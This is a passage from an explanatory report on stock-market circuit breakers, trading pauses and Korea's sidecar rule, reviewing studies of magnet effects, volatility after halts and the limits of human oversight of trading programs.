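This finding rests on ten jumps in the main futures contract. Jumps might also accompany any large fall, so Jian and colleagues checked five trading days in June 2015, before there was a circuit breaker, when the index twice fell more than 5 percent. Jumps had no statistically significant link with the distance to an imaginary 5 percent threshold, but with so few jumps, a real link could easily fail to reach significance. In the main contract, the estimated link was a little under half as strong in June as in January. In futures on another index,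 the SSE 50, it was stronger in June than in January. Counting only downward jumps strengthens the January result in all three contracts they studied, but their June comparison uses jumps in both directions.

Their data also stop at the first halt each day, because they thought the halt would bias the later figures. The study therefore leaves out the falls from 5 to 7 percent, the part of the episode that looks most like a rush to trade.

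Other researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect during the same four days. Sifat and Mohamad list one study that found one (Wong and colleagues 2020) and one that did not (Hao 2016). They also describe work by Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019), who used records of individual orders and found that the halts did not reduce the pressure to sell and that order imbalances in individual shares got worse. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao examined how the effects spread between two classes of Chinese shares, and concluded that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. The rule plainly failed to calm the market, but it is much less clear how much of the fall it caused.

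### The US halts of March 2020

The US circuit breaker stopped the market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. All four halts came at the 7 percent threshold. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group gives the exact times.

| Date | Trading stopped | Trading time before the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes 13 seconds | Down 7.6 percent |
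| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 minutes 44 seconds | Down 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | Down 12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 hours 26 minutes | Down 5.2 percent |

In May 2022 the World Federation of Exchanges published a study of these halts, announced as *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The researchers tracked returns, volatility, spreads and order imbalances around each halt for shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, which usually means placing orders to trade immediately. The researchers consider this inconsistent with a magnet effect.

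Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they tested their model of the optimist and the pessimist. According to Vereckey, they used records of E-mini trades from 2013, when the current US rule began, to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, so a market down 4 percent was three percentage points from a halt. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more common relative to sharp rises.

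The federation is the exchanges' industry group, and its members run circuit breakers. Its chief executive, Nandini Sukumar, used the results to argue that the US breakers "are designed adequately". The federation's interest in the result is a good reason to check the method, but not to dismiss the finding. Chen and colleagues also had a stake, since they were testing their own model.

The two results may differ partly because there was so little trading to study. In total, about ten minutes of trading preceded the first three halts. On 16 March most S&P 500 shares had not completed their opening auctions when the market stopped, so some traders who seemed to be holding back may have been waiting for a share to open. Traders had much time to see a halt coming only on 18 March, when prices slid for two hours. Chen and colleagues have a far larger sample, but the US market reached a threshold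 only in March 2020, so their evidence about trading closest to a threshold must depend heavily on the same few days.

They also studied different things. A trader rushing to reduce her exposure to the whole market would probably sell index futures before shares in a mid-sized company, so a rush could appear in the futures data and not in the federation's. Volatility can also rise without a rush if buyers cancel their orders. The rise in futures volume is better evidence of a rush, but important news also makes people trade more.

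An overnight price limit also complicates the evidence, because it had already stopped some of the selling. Before each of the first three halts, the E-mini fell 5 percent overnight, which was then the limit, and could trade no lower. Some of the selling at 9:30 was probably left over from the night. The limit had delayed those trades, so they are not evidence of a magnet effect. CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent that October.

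Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Buyers who leave early

Before 2020, the market-wide rule had stopped US trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange that day and found that traders cancelled an unusual number of limit orders to buy in the nine minutes before the Dow approached its threshold. Sifat and Mohamad count this study as evidence for the magnet effect.

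In New York, demand for immediate trades rose and the supply of waiting orders fell. Demand also rose in China, but supply held steady. When buyers leave, the price can drop to the threshold quickly even if no seller is in a hurry.

But buyers may cancel bids for reasons other than fear of a halt. Buyers in October 1997 may have distrusted the prices, as many firms did on 6 May 2010. Data from one day's trading is not enough to tell these motives apart.

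### A count of 33 studies

Sifat and Mohamad's survey lists 33 studies of the magnet effect published up to 2020. By their classification, 21 found it and 12 did not. Only three are about market-wide halts. Most of the others look at limits on the price of a single share, and many cover Asian exchanges, where such limits are especially common.

Only two of the five studies of futures found a magnet effect, compared with 19 of the other 28 studies. This makes sense if traders rush because they fear being locked in, since someone who can't trade one futures contract can often trade a close substitute. Arak and Cook (1997) found a mild repellent effect in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to move back from the limit after a large overnight change. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a similar effect for Chinese shares.

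The count is weak evidence. Nine of the 33 studies are about China, and they split four to five. Twelve of the 33 used only end-of-day prices, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a limit. How to classify a study is also debatable. Jian and colleagues present their work as support for the magnet effect, while Sifat and Mohamad read an earlier version as mostly evidence of cooling. The survey concludes that researchers are far from a consensus.

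### Compared with what?

A magnet effect is hard to detect mainly because a market near its threshold is already falling fast. Large falls usually come with high volatility, heavy trading and nervous buyers, whether or not a halt is close. To find the effect, researchers have to know how the same market would have behaved without the rule.

Suppose the market is down 6 percent on 100 days. It would go on to fall 7 percent on 30 of them without a circuit breaker, but does so on 40 with a circuit breaker that halts trading at that point. The magnet effect is the extra ten days. A researcher who studies only the 40 days with halts will see prices fall quickly to the threshold on all of them, and can't tell which ten halts the rule caused. A standard statistical test would need roughly 350 days on which the market was down 6 percent with the rule, and another 350 without it, to have a good chance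 of detecting the difference, but the US has had only five days with market-wide halts since 1988.

A market can fall close to a halt threshold without traders rushing to trade before the halt. On the afternoon of 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 began to fall in the last 35 minutes of trading and finished 12 percent down, one percentage point short of the second threshold. Reaching that 13 percent threshold can't trigger a halt after 3:25 p.m., so traders had no halt to fear during almost all of the fall. The Working Group links the fall to President Trump's remark that the virus might not be under control until July or August.

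Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing comparison. Jian and colleagues' June 2015 test compares the market with itself at another time, when the news and investors' mood were different. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), discussed by Sifat and Mohamad, compared US shares that had new price limits with shares that did not. Traders with good information seemed to avoid trading near the limits, which is evidence against a rush. This design is stronger because both groups of shares traded through the same events, but it can't be used for a market-wide halt, which leaves no unaffected shares for comparison.

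Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, widen the sample to nine halts in six countries, all in March 2020. They fit a curve to trading activity before each halt to see whether trading sped up as the halt approached. The extra countries add less evidence than their number suggests, because investors everywhere were reacting to the same pandemic. Even if trading did speed up, the curve cannot show why. Dong and colleagues also simulate individual traders on a computer (an agent-based model). Researchers can run such a simulation with and without a price limit, but the result depends on how they program the traders to behave.

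Prices can also move towards a limit because traders push them there. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that large investors in China drove shares up towards their daily limit and sold them the next day. In price data alone, this could look the same as a magnet effect.

### Halts in the laboratory

In 2001, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran the same laboratory market with and without a halt. Some traders sometimes had private information about what an asset would pay. Traders hurried their orders when a halt was close, and halts did not bring prices nearer to the asset's true value.

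Unlike the earlier experiments, the one in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) had news that kept arriving during the halt. Each participant held one share. If the market turned out to be safe, the share paid its full value at the end. If not, everyone still holding a share had to sell, and each sale lowered the price for the next person. All participants saw the same stream of good and bad signals about which outcome was coming.

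As a group, participants would have earned most by holding their shares to the end. But anyone who sold before the others got a better price, so Magnani and Munro expected the first sale once the signals put the chance of trouble at between 67 and 80 percent. On average, participants sold too early. When the signals were unreliable, a circuit breaker made them sell even earlier in some sessions and left them worse off. It left them better off when the signals were reliable, without changing when they sold.

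This experiment comes closer to evidence about human judgement than anything in the market data, because the halt helped when people could learn something during it. But the participants were deciding about their own shares, not looking for a fault in a program. The experiment also included no trading programs, so it can't show whether automated sellers would rush in the same way.

### The thresholds most at risk

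The evidence makes a magnet effect plausible but does not establish how large it is. China's rule had nearly every feature that should make the effect worse. Its first threshold was 5 percent, which is tight for a volatile market and lower than the 7 percent used in the US. A market spends more time near a tight threshold, so traders have reason to worry about it more often. The Working Group considered lowering the US threshold to 5 percent but decided against it.

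The small gap between China's thresholds was probably a more serious mistake. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the rest of the day. In the US, the second threshold is six points beyond the first and triggers only another 15-minute halt. The S&P 500 never reached that second threshold in March 2020, even on the day it fell 12 percent. This comparison covers two days in China and four in the US, and the news was different, but the contrast fits both of the main theories.

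A short halt should worry traders less than a long one, but the research on brief halts in single shares is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad list studies of Nasdaq and London that found a magnet effect, and studies of German and Spanish exchanges that did not. This may be partly because the German limits vary with volatility, as Chen recommends.

The results for futures suggest that the rush to trade before a halt also depends on whether traders can use another market during it. China's rule stopped shares and index futures together, so investors could not use one to protect themselves against a fall in the other. Coordinated halts, which many people wanted after the flash crash, prevent orders from moving to another market, but they also give traders a stronger reason to sell before the halt begins.

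## Whether markets are calmer after a halt, and whether people are the reason

The aftermath of a halt is easier to study than the rush before it if the halt covers a single security. Market-wide halts are rare, but there were 10,763 halts in single securities in 2025, according to the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The committee represents the exchanges and FINRA, which jointly run LULD, the US system of price bands and five-minute halts.

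### One stock from price band to auction

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price. The band extends 5 percent on either side of it, so trades can execute only between $23.75 and $26.25. The band moves when a new average differs from the reference price by at least 1 percent. For most smaller companies, the band extends 10 percent on either side.

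A burst of selling now uses up the waiting bids, and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75. This starts a 15-second countdown called a limit state. Buyers can end it by buying all the shares offered at that price, and sellers can end it by cancelling their offers. In 2025 about eight in nine limit states ended without a halt.

If the offers are still there after 15 seconds, the company's main listing exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes, and every US market stops trading the shares. Traders can still send and cancel orders. The main exchange then tries to reopen trading with a single-price auction. The price must fall within a range called a collar, say from $22.50 to $25. If it doesn't, the exchange can extend the pause and widen the collar. If the auction succeeds at $24, that becomes the new reference price, and trading resumes with a band from $22.80 to $25.20.

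### Rougher trading on Nasdaq

The best-known study of these pauses, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), found that on the Nasdaq exchange they helped traders find an accurate price during the break, but made prices more volatile and trading more expensive afterwards.

According to their 2017 draft, Hautsch and Horvath collected all 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, and kept the 195 with enough trading before and after to measure the pause's effects. An older rule, which LULD began to replace in April 2013, paused trading in a share after its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

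Both rules stopped trading on every US exchange at once, so there was no unpaused market for comparison. Hautsch and Horvath instead searched the 17 months before the first rule and found 1,755 occasions when the same stocks moved more than 5 percent in five minutes. They matched each pause with an average of about nine earlier moves in the same stock and direction.

They then compared the changes in the two groups. Suppose volatility rises from 50 to 450 around the pauses, and from 50 to 250 around the earlier moves. They would attribute the extra 200 to the pause rule, assuming the groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

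By this measure, volatility was about twice as high for half an hour after a pause as it would have been without one, and spreads were about 20 percent wider for an hour. Both were also higher before the pause, which Hautsch and Horvath attribute to the magnet effect. But traders offered about 25 percent more shares near the best prices before a pause, perhaps because they felt safer trading against a sharp move when a halt might protect them.

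The evidence on accuracy comes from orders that traders placed during the pause. Traders eventually cancelled about 70 percent of these orders, compared with over 80 percent on ordinary days, so they seem to have been fairly serious about them. Hautsch and Horvath calculated what the price would have been at each moment if these orders had been matched. After a rise, this price settled quickly and stayed well above its level before the pause. After a fall, it tended to recover during the pause and then drop back when trading resumed. Individual stocks varied widely around both patterns.

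The doubling of volatility is probably an overestimate. Under the older rule, a stock had to move 10 percent to trigger a pause, but only just over 5 percent to enter the comparison group. Under LULD, a price that bounced back within 15 seconds caused no pause, but a similar bounce before 2010 could put a stock in the comparison group. The paused stocks may therefore have already been in worse trouble than the stocks they were compared with.

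### Calmer trading in Tokyo

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, find the opposite for the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They object that comparing periods before and after a rule can confuse its effects with those of other changes, such as the growth of high-frequency trading. They instead make use of the fact that Tokyo's rules set the trigger in yen rather than as a percentage.

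Suppose a pause is triggered when any share priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen moves by 30 yen. A share at 1,000 yen has to move 3 percent to trigger a pause, but one at 1,490 yen has to move only about 2 percent. If news moves both by 2.5 percent, trading pauses only in the second. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences to estimate the effect of the pause itself, with data on the 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021.

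| | Nasdaq study | Tokyo study |
|---|---|---|
| When most of the pauses happened | During trading, often in the morning | At the morning opening |
| What ended a pause | A five-minute timer, then an auction | Enough opposing orders, or a price limit that widened every three minutes |
| Comparison | Earlier moves in the same stocks | Stocks closer to or further from their trigger |
| Volatility afterwards | About double for 30 minutes | Lower |
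| Spreads afterwards | About 20 percent wider for an hour | Narrower |

In Tokyo, the improvement came from traders who placed orders against the direction of the move, at prices good enough to pull the share price back. At 9 a.m. on 13 March 2020, during the pandemic sell-off, the waiting orders for Toyota implied an opening price of 5,850 yen. New orders arrived while the exchange widened the limit three times, and the shares opened at 9:09 at 5,926 yen.

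The Tokyo study's method is more convincing, but its result may not carry over to the US. Most of the pauses it covers delayed an opening auction rather than interrupting trading already under way. The Tokyo exchange also waits for a price within the limit, so a pause can last as long as the imbalance does. People most want a halt to work when prices are falling, but the benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

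Other studies are just as divided. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq trading halts*, studied halts for company news. When traders had only five minutes to post quotes before reopening, spreads more than doubled afterward and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. Hautsch and Horvath cite Zimmermann (2013), who found that pauses on Germany's Xetra exchange reduced uncertainty about prices, and Abad and Pascual (2010), who found that trading in Spain took about two hours to return to normal after a pause. The Spanish study had no good comparison group, so it can't show whether the pauses prolonged or shortened the disturbance.

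### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The US system's first large market-wide shock came on Monday 24 August 2015. Share prices had fallen overnight around the world, and the E-mini reached its 5 percent limit before the US stock market opened. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, according to the SEC staff's research note, whose main findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

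The exchanges declared 1,278 single-security halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Exchange-traded products, mostly funds, accounted for 1,061 of the halts. Those halts affected 327 products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. On NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these products, 79 products halted five times or more.

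Arbitrage by market makers normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, market makers had trouble working out what those shares were worth. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Trading in other shares had halted, and restrictions on short selling made it harder for market makers to protect themselves. Missing share prices can't fully explain the low fund prices, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also traded well below its value, though all the shares it held had opened on time.

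SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than those that followed it least. Large jumps in trading and large drops in waiting orders also made a halt more likely, but a fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict one. This suggests that investors were selling the whole US market through these funds while market makers pulled back. It explains why the funds halted, but not why so many halted repeatedly.

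### Why trading kept stopping

Many of the later halts happened while prices were recovering. More than 60 percent of the day's halts followed a rise, partly because the price bands narrowed at 9:45. For the first 15 minutes of trading, the bands were twice their normal width, so an actively traded fund could fall 10 percent before it reached the edge. After 9:45, it could rise only 5 percent before it halted. A market maker described this to Wilson and colleagues as "elevator down" at the open and "stairs up" afterwards. Fifty halts began at 9:45.

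NYSE Arca's reopening collars made the recovery even slower. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015) lists the collars as 1 percent for securities above $50, 2 percent for those between $25 and $50, and 5 percent for cheaper ones.

Suppose a fund worth $96 falls to $80 and halts. With a 1 percent collar, it can reopen at no more than $80.80, so many buyers' orders go unfilled. After 9:45, a quick rise to $84.84 halts it again. It then reopens at no more than $85.69, halts at $89.97, reopens at up to $90.87 and halts at $95.41. It can reopen at about $96 only after this fourth halt. By then it has been closed for at least 20 minutes, mostly because the rules prevented it from returning to a sensible price.

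Bad reference prices caused other halts. If a security opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the reference price. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $100, a fund worth $90 would get a reference price of $60, so its first trade near $90 would be far outside the band.

The market-wide circuit breaker also had a data problem. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on the NYSE, so it fell only 5.2 percent, while a calculation from actual trades put the value of the index fund's shares down about 8 percent. On current prices, the market would have passed the 7 percent threshold.

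### How the reopening rules changed

NYSE Arca told the SEC that its collars had been too narrow and proposed widening them to 3, 5 and 10 percent as a temporary measure. It later adopted collars that widen if a pause continues, which the SEC called "a measured and transparent process". With these collars, the fund in the example above could reopen much closer to $96 after a single, longer pause.

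An amendment the SEC approved in 2017 keeps a security paused until its main exchange reopens it, even if this takes more than ten minutes. Other exchanges must wait, according to Markets Media's *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*. This keeps buyers and sellers together. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Thirteenth Amendment* added a requirement to publish the auction's reference price, its collars and how many times the exchange has extended the pause. Traders can now tell whether a security is about to reopen.

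The exchanges also replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price when a security opens without a trade. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the system permanent, and the exchanges stopped doubling the bands at the open. Hautsch and Horvath's data end in June 2014, so their results describe pauses under the old reopening rules. Later pauses may do less harm, because the main exchange can now wait for buyers.

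### Who used the minutes?

These studies contain almost no evidence about human oversight. Neither the Nasdaq study nor the Tokyo study separates people's orders from programs' orders. After a pause, the price of a Nasdaq share moved less closely with the rest of the market. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that this might be because programs react to a pause differently from people, but they had no data to test the idea. Kasahara and Yamada used the price, size, direction and millisecond timing of each order to show which orders moved the price, but they did not show who had decided to send them.

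On Nasdaq, bids and offers settled near a new level soon after the pause began, and Hautsch and Horvath infer that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. Programs could easily have produced this pattern, since they can send new quotes in a fraction of a second. Traders who had already decided what the share was worth could also have produced it, as in the five-second pause of 2010. But the pattern gives little reason to think that people spent five minutes examining the evidence and then changed the price.

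Market data also can't rule out that people were working during a halt, because a risk manager who uses the pause to confirm that a program is behaving properly may not change any orders. To measure oversight, researchers would need firms' own records and would have to know which orders came from programs. They would also need records of similar faults that no pause interrupted, to see whether staff caught more faults when they had extra time.

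The closest thing to such a record is a set of interviews with market makers that the consultancy McKinsey did for the NYSE after 24 August. Wilson and colleagues report that some market makers could not place more orders until someone manually overrode a risk limit. They also think automatic safety checks probably misclassified the extreme prices as faulty data and withdrew some firms from trading until the prices could be confirmed. People were clearly involved, but much of their work was restarting systems that their own firms' limits had stopped. The report doesn't record how long these checks took or whether they found any real faults.

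The number of halts must also have limited what people could do. If 1,000 halts occur within an hour, a new one begins every 3.6 seconds on average. If ten of a trader's 50 funds halt at once, the trader can't spend five minutes on each, because the five-minute pauses overlap.

### Who decides that it is safe to reopen?

After a US single-stock halt, a timer and an auction determine when trading resumes. The auction shows that people or programs have placed enough orders to trade at some price within the collar. It doesn't show why the price moved, and nobody has to confirm that the cause has gone away.

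Suppose a faulty program caused the halt and still has 200,000 shares to sell by mistake. If buyers want them all at $24, the auction succeeds and trading resumes. But the firm that owns the program could still lose a lot of money, and the program can keep selling if it has not finished.

After 24 August, one trader told McKinsey that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". The later reforms moved in that direction. This is a sensible way to prevent repeated halts, but a supervisor needs a different test, such as whether the firm has found the fault and cancelled the remaining orders. An exchange could ask the firm behind most of the selling to confirm its orders before the auction. But everyone else would have to wait for the answer, and a firm with a genuine reason to sell might have to reveal its plans.

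At the NYSE, the firm responsible for orderly trading in a share, called its designated market maker, can open trading in it by hand. In 2015, if the price was far from the previous close, the firm normally had to publish an expected range, wait at least three minutes and get approval from a floor official. On 24 August that year, these firms committed about six times their usual capital, which helped to steady prices. But the NYSE had opened only 71 percent of its securities by 9:45, compared with the usual 98 percent by 9:35. The delay gave people time to judge each share, but it left traders elsewhere with fewer prices to guide them.

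The exchange could also waive the requirement to publish ranges on very volatile days, because the procedure took too long when many shares needed it at once. Asking people to approve each restart generally has this problem, because they have the least time for each one on the days with the most halts.

Longer trading hours will add to the demands on staff. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges had scheduled to begin in December 2026. The planned hours are 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., so a firm whose programs trade overnight will need someone awake who can recognise a fault and has the authority to stop the programs.

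## What happens when only some traders or some markets are slowed

A US single-stock halt stops trading in a share on every exchange at once. Other throttles slow only one kind of order or one market. Exchanges first tried these narrower throttles on program trading, which many people blamed for the crash of October 1987. The evidence on these rules is again mostly about prices and trading volume, not human oversight.

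### Slowing index arbitrage in New York

In early 1988 the New York Stock Exchange barred index arbitrage orders from its electronic order system on days when the Dow had moved more than 50 points. Firms could still send clerks to the trading floor with the same orders, so the rule slowed index arbitrage without preventing it.

That October the exchange adopted the sidecar as part of its Rule 80A. When S&P 500 futures fell 12 points below their previous close, the exchange diverted program orders for stocks in the index to a separate file for five minutes. It then paired the buy orders with the sell orders as far as it could and let them trade. Program orders were those that formed part of a basket of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more in total, so the sidecar did not slow a computer that was selling only one company's stock.

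In 1990 the New York Stock Exchange added a limit known as the collar, which applied only to index arbitrage. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points from its previous close, an arbitrageur could sell a share in the S&P 500 only if its last price change had been upward. If a share traded at $50 and then at $49.75, the arbitrageur had to wait until somebody paid more than $49.75. Once the Dow had risen 50 points, an arbitrageur could buy a share only if its last price change had been downward. The exchange lifted the collar when the Dow returned to within 25 points of its previous close.

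The exchange did not want selling in the Chicago futures market to spread to shares, as it had in 1987. Overdahl and McMillan (1998) found in *Another Day, Another Collar* that index arbitrage declined when the collar was triggered, but futures and share prices stayed linked.

Ordinary investors, rather than arbitrageurs, may have brought share and futures prices back together. If futures fall to 1 percent below the value of the shares, a pension fund that wants to reduce its holdings will sell shares, because they fetch more. A fund that wants to buy will choose futures, because they cost less. Both decisions narrow the gap between the two prices.

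If the collar was meant to separate the two markets, it failed. The same result suggests that it did less damage than its critics feared, because prices in the two markets did not drift far apart. A later study of Rule 80A (Goldstein, 2015) even found a small fall in intraday volatility. Neither study examined whether anyone supervised trading programs better.

The exchange had set the triggers in points, so they shrank in percentage terms as the indexes rose. The collar's 50-point trigger was about 1.7 percent of the Dow in the summer of 1990 but only 0.6 percent in 1998, when the collar took effect on most trading days. The sidecar's trigger, a 12-point fall in S&P 500 futures, went from more than 4 percent to about 1 percent over the sidecar's lifetime. In February 1999 the exchange raised the collar's trigger to about 2 percent and abolished the sidecar. Lee links the end of the sidecar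 to an SEC finding that halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what something is worth. The exchange dropped the collar in 2007 because it had decided that the collar no longer did much to limit volatility.

### Korea's sidecar and its circuit breaker

Korea introduced a sidecar in 1996 and still has this rule, which suspends program sell orders when index futures fall sharply and program buy orders when they rise sharply. On Kosdaq, the secondary market, the rule applies only when Kosdaq futures move at least 6 percent and the share index moves at least 3 percent in the same direction.

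Futures trading continues during the five minutes, so a fund that urgently needs to reduce its risk can sell futures while it waits to sell its basket of shares. Individual investors' ordinary orders also continue. Korea defines program trading by baskets of shares, so a program that trades a single stock can keep trading too.

The sidecar is easy to confuse with Korea's circuit breaker, which stops everyone. The table compares the two on KOSPI, the main market.

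| | Sidecar | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | KOSPI 200 futures rise or fall 5 percent and stay there for one minute | The KOSPI index falls 8 percent and stays there for one minute |
| What stops | Program orders in the direction of the move | All trading in KOSPI shares |
| Length | 5 minutes | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| Times used before 2026 | 60 | 6 |
| Times used in 2026 | At least 63 by 4 December | At least 10 by 6 November |

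Sidecar activations came in bursts. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 on KOSPI and 32 on Kosdaq by 23 September. KOSPI's next activation came on 13 October, its first since 20 August, according to *코스피, 4%대 급락…두 달 만에 매도 사이드카* (뉴스토마토, 2026). Twelve more followed in about six weeks. *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다*, in the business daily 이데일리 (2026), reports that KOSPI's total for the year had reached 62 by 25 November, more than in the previous 24 years combined. Another activation came on 4 December.

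Many of these sidecars stopped buying rather than selling. On 24 November the exchange suspended program buying at 9:06 a.m., after Jensen Huang's return to lead the chip company Nvidia set off a rally. Two minutes later the KOSPI was up 5.6 percent, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

Circuit breaker halts are harder to count. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) lists seven KOSPI halts in 2026 by 13 July, and two more followed that month. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls the 6 November halt the tenth. But *하루에 수천만원씩 날아갔다”…코스피 8% 폭락에 개미들 '패닉'* (이, 2026) reports circuit breakers on both markets on 15 October, which would make the November halt at least the eleventh.

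### What happened after the sidecars

On several days the market kept falling after the sidecar ended. On 28 July KOSPI opened 5.26 percent down, and the exchange activated sidecars on both markets early in the session. By 10:16 a.m. KOSPI was down 8.04 percent and trading had halted, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A sidecar also preceded a full halt on 13 July.

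The fall was slower the next day, 29 July. KOSPI was down more than 4.5 percent when the sidecar began at about 10:55 a.m. Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* records that the circuit breaker followed at 12:32 p.m. The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp decline* (2026) attributes the fall to individual investors selling large companies such as the chipmaker SK hynix. The sidecar does not apply to those investors, so it could do little about a fall caused by their selling.

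Sometimes the market falls too fast for the sidecar to come first. On 6 November the circuit breaker halted trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening. On 8 June the circuit breaker stopped everyone first, and the sidecar held back program sellers only at about 9:34 a.m., according to 메트로신문's *코스피, 서킷 브레이커 이어 '매도 사이드카' 발동...올해 11번째* (2026). The sidecar is supposed to be an early, mild restriction, so it is not much use after the circuit breaker has already halted trading.

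Other sidecars were not followed by a full trading halt. On 30 October the exchange suspended program selling at 10:04 a.m., and the index was down 4.95 percent at 10:38, according to 뉴스토마토's *코스피 4%대 급락에 매도 사이드카* (2026). On 4 December the market opened almost 2 percent up, then fell and triggered sidecars on both KOSPI and Kosdaq, according to 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026). KOSPI closed down 5.01 percent, less than the 8 percent fall that stops all trading.

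The sidecar on 30 October was the year's 28th on the sell side. By then KOSPI had had nine or ten full halts (counts differ), so at least 18 of the 28 sidecars were not followed by a full halt on the same day. This doesn't prove that the sidecars worked, since most falls of 5 percent would stop short of 8 percent anyway. But the days when losses deepened, which are the ones that make the news, are a minority.

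### Do the sidecars make things worse?

Critics whom Lee quotes argue that orders pile up while program trading is suspended and flood in when it resumes. They also expect traders to hurry to trade as the move in futures prices approaches 5 percent, which is the magnet effect. They doubt that a five-minute suspension can change what investors think of the market.

The July falls are weak evidence for the first two claims. If a backlog of program orders had caused the losses on 29 July, the index should have fallen most at about 11 a.m., when those orders could trade again, but it took another hour and a half for the loss to reach 8 percent. On 28 July the market opened more than 5 percent down, so share traders had little time to rush to trade before the sidecar took effect. To test either claim properly, researchers would need records of individual orders in the minutes around each activation.

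The third claim is more persuasive, but it may judge the sidecar by something it was not designed to do. *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026) reports that the Korea Exchange says the sidecar is meant to keep shocks from passing between the futures and share markets, and rejects calls to abolish it now. On that view, the rule has not failed if shares fall for a long time because investors have decided they are worth less. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that some correction was inevitable after the market had overheated, and that nobody had complained about the abnormal rise.

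If the Korean sidecar keeps futures selling from reaching shares, as the exchange intends, share prices should follow futures less closely during the five-minute suspension. Rule 80A failed a similar test in New York, which weakens the exchange's defence. However, Rule 80A's collar still allowed arbitrage under some conditions, whereas the sidecar suspends one side of it completely. Comparing futures and share prices inside and outside the five minutes would show whether the stricter rule works better.

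The rule probably also does not cover some of the selling in 2026. At the end of May, Korean fund companies listed leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and five of the seven circuit breakers by mid-July came after that. Such a fund promises a multiple of a share's daily return, so it has to sell after the share falls. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and promises double the return, so it holds $200 million of exposure to the share. If the share falls 5 percent, the exposure is worth $190 million and the investors' money $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it has to sell $10 million.

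As with portfolio insurance in 1987, each fall creates more selling. But the sidecar would not normally hold orders from a fund that sells one company's shares, or derivatives tied to them, because the fund is not selling a basket. Lee Jae-won, an analyst at Yuanta Securities Korea, told Financial News that leveraged funds, derivatives positions and foreign investors' basket selling had amplified the July decline. Of these, only the basket selling is clearly program trading.

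### Why the number of activations proves little

Many of the complaints are based on how often the exchange intervenes. In July, it activated a sidecar or a circuit breaker on 16 of 21 trading days. This does not necessarily mean the rule has stopped working, because the exchange has kept its thresholds fixed while the market has become much more volatile. Money Today puts average daily volatility at 1 percent in 2025, 2.88 percent in the first seven months of 2026 and 4.43 percent in July.

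A fixed threshold magnifies changes in volatility. Suppose daily price moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The market will then move by more than 5 percent on about three of the 250 trading days in a year. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 percent, it will do so on about 53 days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a change in volatility still produces a proportionally much larger change in the number of sidecars, whether or not each sidecar does any good.

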